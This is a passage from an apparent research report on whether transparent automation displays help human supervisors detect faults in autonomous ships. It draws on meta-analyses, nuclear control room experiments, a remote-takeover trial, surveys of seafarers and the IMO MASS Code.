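Most of the experiments on wrong advice used students, but reviews of other industries also cover airline pilots, drivers and nuclear reactor operators. Across these industries, transparency has helped more often than it has harmed. However, there is the least evidence for the job most like a ship supervisor's, which is watching automation that acts by itself and is nearly always right.

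### Seventeen experiments, none of them at sea

For their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 articles published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Only 17 reported experiments that compared degrees of transparency in a safety-critical job and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. The oldest dated from 2014. Nine were military, mostly about drones and support for ground troops. The rest came from civil defence, aviation, driving, robotics and nuclear power, and none was maritime.

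The review groups the studies by what participants had to do.

| Participants' task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the automation's proposals | 6 | Measured in 1, with mixed results | No change | Accuracy better in 3, unchanged in 1; responses faster in 2, slower in 1, unchanged in 1 |
| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Better in 3, unchanged in 1 | Lower in 3, higher in 1 | Mostly better, but unchanged in 1 and worse in one nuclear experiment |
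| Monitoring only | 6 | Better in 1, unchanged in 3 | Lower in 1, higher in 1, otherwise unchanged | Measured in 1, unchanged |

Nine studies measured situation awareness. Five found at least some improvement, four found no improvement, and no study found a decline. Two of the five had mixed results. In one of these, on helicopter crews working with drones, awareness improved on SAGAT but not on participants' own SART ratings.

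Four studies found that transparency reduced workload, and two found an increase. Neither increase is alarming. In one study, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they mainly rated physical demand higher, which the researchers attributed to extra reading.

Some aspect of performance got worse in three studies. In one, people took longer to answer proposals, and in another, a nuclear crew monitored less well. In the third, airline pilots had to check a program's suggestions for where to divert an aircraft, and they checked less when the display was more transparent, which is risky if the display is wrong.

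Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency improves performance without adding workload when people respond to the automation's proposals or supervise it. The evidence that it makes responses to proposals more accurate is fairly good. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people got better at both accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones. Later work, including the six pooled experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, is less encouraging about rejecting wrong plans. The 2022 review found no study in which transparency made decisions less accurate, but Gegoff and colleagues cite one in which it did, because people became too inclined to agree with the automation.

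The conclusion about supervising is supported by less evidence. The favourable results come from three studies. Two are by the same group and use similar drone tasks, and the third is the nuclear study. Counting results in this way also gives a study of 10 people as much weight as one of 176. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without experience of the job.

The studies of monitoring support almost no conclusions, because participants watched a robot, a self-driving car or an automated wingman and never had to intervene, which left little performance to measure. A ship's supervisor also spends most of a watch monitoring, but then has to intervene correctly.

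A simple count also doesn't show how much information a display should give. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five military studies and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that further information sometimes made it worse. In the only study that measured situation awareness, showing reasoning and predictions improved it, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. This is a problem for ship displays, because sensor uncertainty is one of the few things on the screen that could warn of a bad reading.

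### Effect sizes, and what happens when automation fails

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, averaged the size of transparency's effects across 81 studies. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the meta-analysis found a large benefit for accuracy, a medium one for speed, and improved situation awareness. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a thesis that Wickens co-advised, gives figures for three outcomes and separates routine work from cases in which the automation failed.

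| Effect of more transparency | Overall | Routine work | When automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |

Effect sizes like these normally express the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average with more transparency − average with less) / standard deviation

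By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 1.02 means that a person using a transparent display makes fewer errors than a person using an ordinary one about 76% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. When the automation failed, the effect was 0.44, which lowers that figure to 62%, so transparency still helped but less than half as much.

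Dependence showed the opposite pattern, rising about four times as much under failure as in routine work. If people were relying on the automation while it was wrong, that was misuse and would help explain why errors fell so little. But Short describes these cases as "failure recovery", which might also cover people who understood why the automation had failed and sensibly went back to using it afterwards. It is impossible to tell from the averages, partly because the studies that measured errors may not be the ones that measured dependence.

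An effect of 0.44 would be valuable on a ship. In the larger Newcastle experiment, 30% of participants noticed the failing compass, and a standard conversion from effect sizes to odds suggests that an effect of this size would raise that to about 49%. This is only a rough guide, because in many transparency experiments a failure is a wrong recommendation rather than an unannounced fault.

In Short's own experiments, 208 and 163 participants decided whether to close a school using an aid's snowfall forecasts, with or without the raw data behind them. The aid was right 70% or 90% of the time. Short found trends suggesting that the raw data helped more when the aid was less reliable. If that holds for ships, where the software should be right far more than 90% of the time, Sargent and colleagues' averages may overstate the benefit of transparency there.

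Another meta-analysis reached a much less favourable result. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. It grouped them by how many types of information the transparent display added, to avoid mixing unlike comparisons. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi) describes an analysis of ten comparable studies, which could not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

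Both results can be right. One extra type of information should have a smaller effect than a whole new display, and ten studies may be too few to detect it. Failing to establish a benefit also doesn't show that there is none. But Rajabiyazdi's approach matches designers' usual choice of whether to add a particular layer.

Rajabiyazdi also points out that a designer needs to know the likely effect in a new system, not just the average over old ones. If the true effect differs from one system to another with a standard deviation τ, then in about 95% of new systems it will lie roughly within

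average effect ± 2τ

Sargent and colleagues found an average reduction in errors of 0.99. If τ were 0.6, a figure chosen for illustration, the range would run from −0.2 to 2.2, so a display could slightly increase errors on a particular ship despite the large average benefit.

### Three experiments with reactor operators

Nuclear control rooms provide some of the best evidence from working professionals. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant.

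Two of the control room studies dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers, protections, and interlocks, which block actions under certain conditions. The crews operated the plant themselves and responded when something went wrong. Transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the component it was acting on, and crews could open a separate display to examine a controller in detail. Crews also received messages about what the automation was doing.

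Transparency helped in both experiments. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews responded faster to minor and major disturbances, detected more deviations in the plant, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. Crews rated their own awareness higher only in the second experiment, when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

These are among the most encouraging results on fault detection in any industry, because professionals had to notice problems while running a realistic plant. But the crews were detecting deviations in the plant, which is a different task from noticing that the automation itself has gone wrong. A display that reports the automation's activity may be less help in detecting the automation's own faults.

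In the third experiment, the automation carried out the whole procedure for starting the plant from cold, while the crew monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. With the ordinary displays, crews had to work out what the automation was doing from the plant's readings. The transparent version added two displays showing the current step, any alerts, and the automation's past and upcoming actions. The extra displays made no difference to awareness, workload or success in the start-up, and crews who had them detected fewer deviations and did less checking.

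Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews may have lacked the capacity to watch the plant and the automation at once, or that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and colleagues, who date the experiment to 2009, also cite it as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. The workload ratings did not rise, but this does not rule out overload, because people can keep their workload steady by dropping some of their checks, and these crews did check less.

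The content of the displays may also have mattered. They listed what the automation was doing, but the available descriptions don't mention any explanation of why. In the component experiments, awareness improved only when crews were told the reason for a failure, so a list of steps may have been the wrong information to add.

The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the start-up experiment changed the type of automation, the crew's job and where the information appeared together, and also used a different measure of awareness. A useful follow-up would keep the start-up automation and compare showing the same information on separate displays with showing it on the plant displays that crews already use. If detection recovered on the plant displays, the layout would be the cause. Otherwise, the problem would more likely be supervising this kind of automation.

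### What kind of automation a ship has

A collision avoidance system that manoeuvres by itself is most like the start-up automation, because it runs the whole sequence from detecting a target to turning the ship, and its supervisor has to follow both the software and the traffic. Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that transparency will help with such automation, so their warning applies to this system too.

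There are two reasons to expect a better result at sea. First, an encounter with one or two ships involves far fewer readings than starting a reactor, so a supervisor is more likely to be able to follow them all. Second, designers can draw the information on the radar picture, as van de Merwe and colleagues do with most of their layers, which is closer to the component displays in the nuclear experiments. A remote operation centre with a map on one screen and explanations on another is closer to the layout that failed.

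Other equipment on the same ship resembles the nuclear components. An autopilot holding a heading is a controller, and in the Newcastle experiments the fault was in the compass that fed it. The nuclear results therefore give more support to showing the state of the autopilot and both compasses beside the heading than to explaining the collision avoidance system's plan on a separate screen. For decision aids, studies of people responding to proposals are a better guide than the nuclear results, because the officer has to accept or reject what the aid recommends.

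### How little of the maritime literature is experimental

Researchers have written many papers on transparency in shipping but have rarely tested it. A 2024 systematic review found 22 publications on decision transparency for autonomous ships, published between 2012 and September 2023. Thirteen discussed strategies such as managing risk, eight discussed ways of showing decisions, and four discussed technology, with some covering more than one. None evaluated how its proposals affected an operator's situation awareness, although many used the term.

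*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies published up to March 2025. A study could qualify by discussing trust, displays, safety validation or regulation without testing anything, so the review does not necessarily contain more evidence than a smaller one. After removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues kept 100 of 115 records, or 87%. Van de Merwe and colleagues, who required an experiment with different degrees of transparency, kept about 1%. The searches covered different fields, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they show how much the size of a review depends on what it accepts as evidence.

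Zhang and colleagues recommend displays that adapt to the operator's state, for example by showing less when the operator is overloaded. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, also favour adaptive displays over constant high transparency. This is a sensible response to overload, but it could make faults harder to detect. The supervisor is likely to be busiest when traffic is heaviest, and the display might then hide the item that would have revealed a missed ship. The nearest evidence comes from Tatasciore and colleagues, who let people choose how much to see and found no improvement in rejecting wrong advice. A display that adjusts itself could do better or worse, so it would need to be tested separately.

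### What pooling cannot fix

Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled studies in which transparency meant showing the raw data behind a recommendation, giving a confidence rating, or explaining the algorithm beforehand. These should have very different effects on fault detection, so a designer cannot use the average over all three to choose among them.

The studies also use different comparison displays. Skraaning and colleagues note that experiments on the SAT model often lack a baseline condition without transparency. In such an experiment, a full display can turn out no better than a partial one, even if both are much better than the displays ships have now.

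Selective publication can make an average benefit look larger than it is. In an experiment with two groups of 20 people, a difference is statistically significant by the usual test only if it is at least 0.64 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations and journals published only significant benefits, every published effect would be at least three times the true effect, and so would their average. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this bias, and also found that many studies reported their results incompletely. Van de Merwe and colleagues left out theses and technical reports, where disappointing results are more likely to appear.

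The word "failure" also covers two kinds of error that Short distinguishes, those that come from predicting an uncertain world and those in the algorithm. If another ship turns unexpectedly, the prediction will be wrong even though the software worked correctly, and displaying its reasoning would not have exposed a fault. If the software has miscalculated the other ship's speed, raw data might reveal the mistake. A meta-analysis that combines both kinds of error could underestimate how well a display exposes real faults, or overestimate it if most of the experimental failures were unusually easy to check.

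More awareness scores also cannot make up for the shortage of studies with realistic faults. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better awareness tended to perform better, but the association was only moderate. That association does not necessarily hold for a single hidden fault, as the awareness scores in the larger Newcastle experiment showed.

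## Sea trials, remote operation centres and surveys of seafarers

Ships in service develop real faults in real traffic, so records from them could show how often supervisors catch a fault. In their 2026 accounts, shipping companies and their suppliers explain where supervisors sit and what equipment they use, but don't report this rate.

### Who watches automated ships, and from where

On large ships with automated navigation, the supervisor is usually still an officer on the bridge. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* (2026) describes most recent projects as "assisted navigation", in which software supports the bridge team. The Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai fits one such system, made by its subsidiary Avikus, as standard on its new ships. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, also sees the industry's attention moving from fully unmanned ships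 to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice-president of ABS, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them.

People ashore mostly supervise small vessels, such as Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that maps and inspects the seabed (Krogness, *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, 2026). OMS Group has a remote operation centre in Singapore for uncrewed survey vessels. According to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026), the company employs certified master mariners as pilots and keeps a continuous watch. Supervision of larger ships is moving ashore more slowly. The electric cargo ship Marit can cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but in July 2026, while awaiting final approval, it still had two people on board who could take control.

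Neither company says how many vessels each person watches. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) report that most remote operation centres have one operator per vessel. They knew of no published demonstration in which one person supervised several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions.

Companies want to change this ratio because a crew that watches one ship from shore saves little labour. Krogness describes a plan by Kongsberg Maritime and the research institute SINTEF in which a crew sees only the most critical information about each ship until a ship raises an alert. The screens then switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have trouble at once, another crew takes over responsibility. Like the ferry queue in Yang's design, this plan works only if the ship detects its own trouble.

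Avikus, HD Hyundai, ABS and the shipping company Polaris are studying an arrangement in which nobody would be on the bridge of a very large ore carrier in light traffic on the open ocean, although the crew would still be on board. Polaris plans to use the ship's operating data and the crew's response times to decide when the crew needs to return to the bridge.

If the bridge were empty and a compass drifted as it did in the Newcastle experiments, no officer would be there to notice the clouds moving or the mismatch between the ECDIS and the radar. The software would have to detect the fault and alert someone before a transparency display could help.

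### What companies have published about watchkeeping aids

A watchkeeping aid is a decision aid that helps the officer on watch monitor traffic. The container ship company Seaspan has installed one, made by Orca AI, on 100 ships. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (2026) says "real-world test data" suggest such aids reduce the risk of collision in challenging situations. The article doesn't give figures, identify who collected the data, or mention missed or false detections.

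The article describes a different use of the system. Seaspan's managers analysed how their ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure, gave captains feedback, and raised risky patterns with local pilots. Torsten Pedersen, who led the installation and now runs ship management for CMA CGM's own fleet, says safety improved immediately. This is a manager's judgement, made without a comparison group. Even if he is right, captains may have sailed more carefully because someone was reviewing their tracks, in which case the improvement would not be evidence about the display on the bridge.

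To find out how well officers make up for an aid's mistakes, a company would need separate records of what the aid and the officers detected. Suppose officers log every vessel they see before they look at the aid's screen. They log 180 vessels, the aid marks 190, and 171 are on both lists, which makes 199 different vessels. If all the aid's marks are real vessels, a standard estimate of the total, including any that both missed, is

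180 × 190 / 171 = 200

On this estimate, the aid missed ten vessels, the officers saw nine of them, and one went unseen. The formula assumes that officers are as good at finding the vessels the aid misses as the ones it detects, which is what the company would want to know. A small unlit boat is hard for both the aid and the officers to detect, so the true number of unseen vessels would probably be higher.

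The 19 vessels that only the aid marked are also ambiguous, because they could be real vessels that the officers missed or false detections. A company could settle both questions only with a third record, such as a later review of the radar and camera recordings. Even then, the count would cover only one kind of fault and would not include a wrong speed, a wrong rule or a drifting compass.

### A live handover on a research vessel

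Christensen and colleagues tested a handover in a Norwegian harbour using milliAmpere1, a five-metre electric research vessel (not the ferry milliAmpere2). They focused on the time between an alert and a person taking control. During that time, a vision-language model, which is software that interprets images and answers in text, either selects one of several short, cautious paths drawn over the water in the camera image or keeps the vessel where it is. The operator can override the model with a joystick.

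Five people took part. Three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. They imagined being in charge of several ferries in a shore control centre. The researchers told them that when the system detected an anomaly, they would have to take control and steer the vessel to the nearest dock, but not that the anomaly would be a flag on a buoy, warning of divers in the water.

A researcher raised each alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose a manoeuvre. The participant came to the control station once the vessel had started to carry it out. Two screens showed what was happening:

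- The upper screen had a wide camera view, a banner announcing the anomaly, and the model's text about what it had seen, why it mattered and what it proposed to do.
- The lower screen had a map with the vessel's position, its past and predicted path, the area of the anomaly and the time since the system had detected it.

The display therefore covered all three levels of the SAT model: the action, the reasons and the predicted path. All five participants identified the anomaly at least to some extent, took over safely and reached the dock without a collision, but their comments were less favourable.

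Participants were often unsure when the system had first detected the anomaly and what had happened since. The map showed this, but people watching the camera view tended to miss it. Several didn't fully understand whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion, or what its goal was. They wanted the camera view to show the vessel's future path and a safe corridor, and the system to keep tracking the hazard.

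**Workload.** Participants found the model's text too long to read when they had to act. Some found it stressful to follow the camera, text and map at once, while others coped by ignoring the text. The researchers used no rating scales, so there is no workload score to compare with other studies.

Participants trusted the system more when the information was short, current and close to where they were already looking. All five thought the system was more useful than having no guidance, but none tried the task without the system.

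The confusion about who was steering is the most important finding for designers, and the joystick could have made it worse. When the operator moves it, the vessel blends two commands:

thrust = (1 − α) × software's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's command

Here α rises from 0 to 1 during the handover. If the software pushes to port and the operator pushes equally hard to starboard, the software's push has twice the effect at first. The operator's push has more effect only after α passes one-third. The transition may be short, but an operator who doesn't know that the software is still steering could think the joystick has failed. Christensen and colleagues recommend always showing whether the software, the operator or both are in control.

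The trial can't show whether the display helps people notice faults, because the participants knew they would have to take over, a person triggered the alert, and the navigation system had no fault.

The model's text could also have been wrong. In a separate test on harbour images, the same model scored 0.97 out of 1 for understanding ten scenes with a fire, but 0.59 for ten scenes with a diver's flag. Models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy. The model dates from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But an operator who read a confident description of a harmless buoy might steer close to divers. The trial wasn't designed to test how people respond to a mistaken explanation.

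### How long it takes to take control

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues estimated takeover times from something that already happens on ordinary ships. When an officer on watch calls the master to the bridge, the master has to understand an unfamiliar situation quickly and take charge. The researchers treated the ship as "autonomous" from the master's point of view because it had been sailing without the master's involvement. This closely resembles the arrangement Polaris is studying.

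The 47 master mariners who answered the online survey said they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest answers were 10 and 30 minutes respectively. More experienced masters didn't report shorter times.

The survey also asked about particular calls. In their most recent emergency, masters needed an average of 3.2 minutes and had 10.3 minutes available. In their most stressful one, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. The most stressful cases therefore left about five minutes to spare on average, though some may have left none.

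The volunteers gave these figures from memory and may have misjudged how long they took in a crisis. Wróbel and colleagues also acknowledge that 47 volunteers can't represent the world's master mariners. The times include getting to the bridge, which an operator already at a console doesn't have to do.

The crossing encounter shows how these times compare with the reading time that transparency can add. With alert limits of 1 mile and 15 minutes, the alert sounds after seven and a half minutes. The table shows the passing distance if own ship then turns 30 degrees to starboard, again assuming an instantaneous turn.

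| When own ship turns | Passing distance |
|---|---|
| As soon as the alert sounds | 1.8 miles |
| After 2.9 minutes, the average time in an emergency | 1.6 miles |
| After 10 minutes, the longest time in an emergency | 1.0 mile |

If a fuller display added ten seconds of reading, the passing distance in this encounter would shrink by about 23 metres. Ten seconds is nearly twice the 5.7-second delay that extra information caused in one of the vehicle-choice experiments. Getting someone to the bridge takes far longer, so on the open sea the extra reading time is a weak reason to leave out the software's reasoning.

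The reading time matters more when the supervisor is already at the controls and the hazard is close. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on automated inland vessels in which takeovers could take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. They also note that Veitch and colleagues' participants did worse with 20 seconds to respond than with 60. If a takeover needs 20 seconds, ten seconds of reading uses a quarter of the 40 seconds left to an operator who has 60, while an operator who has only 20 has no time to read.

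A good display might also shorten the takeover by helping the supervisor understand the problem sooner. Wróbel and colleagues' survey suggests that bridge alarms and messages could be improved. In the 37 most stressful calls for which masters answered the question, they judged the officer's handover effective in 27, but the alarms and messages effective in only 18 and completely ineffective in 11. Someone called to an empty bridge would have to rely on the alarms and displays, with no officer to explain them.

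All these estimates measure time from when a person or system calls for help. If nobody has noticed a fault, the time before that call could be much longer than the takeover itself, as on the Royal Majesty, where a fault went unnoticed for about 33 hours.

### Why seafarers distrust automation

In 2026, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian university NTNU published a study of written comments by 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists the 12 concerns and needs they identified. Many have little to do with displays, such as who will maintain the equipment, evacuate passengers or handle a power failure. At least four do:

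- **Reliance on alarms.** One respondent wrote that "crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything".
- **Unreliable sensors.** Another thought that today's systems have too many unreliable sensors to run without supervision, and respondents wanted to be able to take manual control.
- **Independent checks.** Respondents asked for backup systems, including several that do the same job and check whether they agree.
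- **Ease of use.** They wanted systems that are easy to use, to repair and to operate by hand, and one thought current systems would have to become considerably better.

The request for independent checks fits the evidence from the Royal Majesty and the Newcastle compass experiments particularly well. Designers could meet it by showing two independent readings side by side, without explaining the software's reasoning.

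None of the respondents quoted in the article asked for such an explanation. By contrast, all seven students in Madsen and colleagues' 2023 study wanted to know how the system built its picture of the traffic. The students had just supervised what they thought was an AI, whereas few of the captains and mates are likely to have supervised an autonomous ship. People may not think to ask for reasons until they have to judge a manoeuvre they didn't plan. The article also quotes only some of the comments, so other respondents may have raised the subject.

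Aalberg was surprised that many respondents worried most about losing their own skills. Their concern is informed by their daily use of autopilots and electronic charts. But the survey can't show that their skills have declined. It also can't show how often officers overlook faults, because they can't report the ones nobody discovered.

A survey is better at showing what might stop people from using a display properly. If officers expect false alarms or think the sensors are unreliable, they may ignore a correct warning. Low trust could also make them check more often, which would help them find faults. The comments don't show which happens on the bridge.

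Despite these doubts, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration specified that new ferries on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing, due to start in autumn 2026, should run with minimal human intervention.

### What the international code requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032. The master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when ashore.

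The code covers cargo ships, so it doesn't apply to passenger ferries such as those at Lavik–Oppedal. IMO asks governments to apply it as far as practicable to cargo vessels under 500 gross tonnage. Many vessels that people now supervise from shore are therefore outside its main scope.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines situational awareness using Endsley's three parts, and a control action using the same steps as the four-stage model. These concepts also underlie the research on transparency, so the code gives designers and regulators a shared vocabulary for discussing what a display should contain.

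One of the code's objectives is to require human oversight and control while ensuring that people and autonomous systems work together effectively. It has separate sections on human oversight, human-centred design, transparency, alert management and override. A 2025 drafting paper published by the Council of the EU records an agreement to put the provisions on human-machine interaction in the chapter on system design. This placement is sensible because a display added to a finished system can show only what the system was built to record.

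The code is "goal-based", which means that it sets out what a system should achieve and addresses functions more than particular equipment. Several provisions affect the supervisor's job:

- **Limits of the software.** An autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within the conditions for which its designers intended it. These conditions include internal ones, such as the failure of a component.
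- **Fallback.** If the ship can no longer stay within its overall operating limits, it should enter a predefined fallback state that avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment.
- **Shared causes.** The risk assessment should consider events that could affect several systems at once, and the protective measures should consist mainly of independent layers.
- **Several ships.** A remote operation centre needs a separate manning document for each ship. If it adds a second ship, the authorities may have to review the assumptions behind its approval.

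The 2024 draft, as Christensen and colleagues quote it, required that people be able to override the navigation system "at all times" and take control immediately. The ship also had to notify its crew and operator when it left its operating limits, and the system could not change the voyage plan without approval.

The provision on detecting limits makes the system responsible for recognising when it is outside its intended conditions, which resolves a question left open in van de Merwe's talk. This should help with faults the software can detect, such as a lost satellite signal, but not with a wrong speed that looks valid. The provision on shared causes is more useful here, because a regulator can cite it when asking what happens if the position, the chart display and the collision avoidance system all depend on one faulty GPS receiver.

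Classification societies helped write the code and will probably do much of the work of applying it. IACS (2026), their international association, contributed definitions and technical input to several chapters. In the ore carrier study, ABS will assess hazards and compare the design with the code. Another society, DNV, has given Avikus's navigation system type approval. This certifies that the product meets a technical standard, but it doesn't by itself show how often an officer would notice the system's mistakes.

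Training standards are also developing. The *RO Training Descriptor*, from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, sets out a phased course leading to a remote operator's certificate.

Regulators can use the voluntary period to collect the missing data. The code allows ships to operate under provisional certificates during testing, with extra safeguards. During these trials, a company could introduce harmless faults and record whether the supervisor notices them. For example, it could offset one compass display while a second crew monitors the true heading. IMO planned to set up a working group in December 2026 to design an "experience-building phase", whose results will inform the mandatory code. If the group asks only for reports of accidents and near misses, its data will be no better than accident reports for calculating how often supervisors miss a fault.
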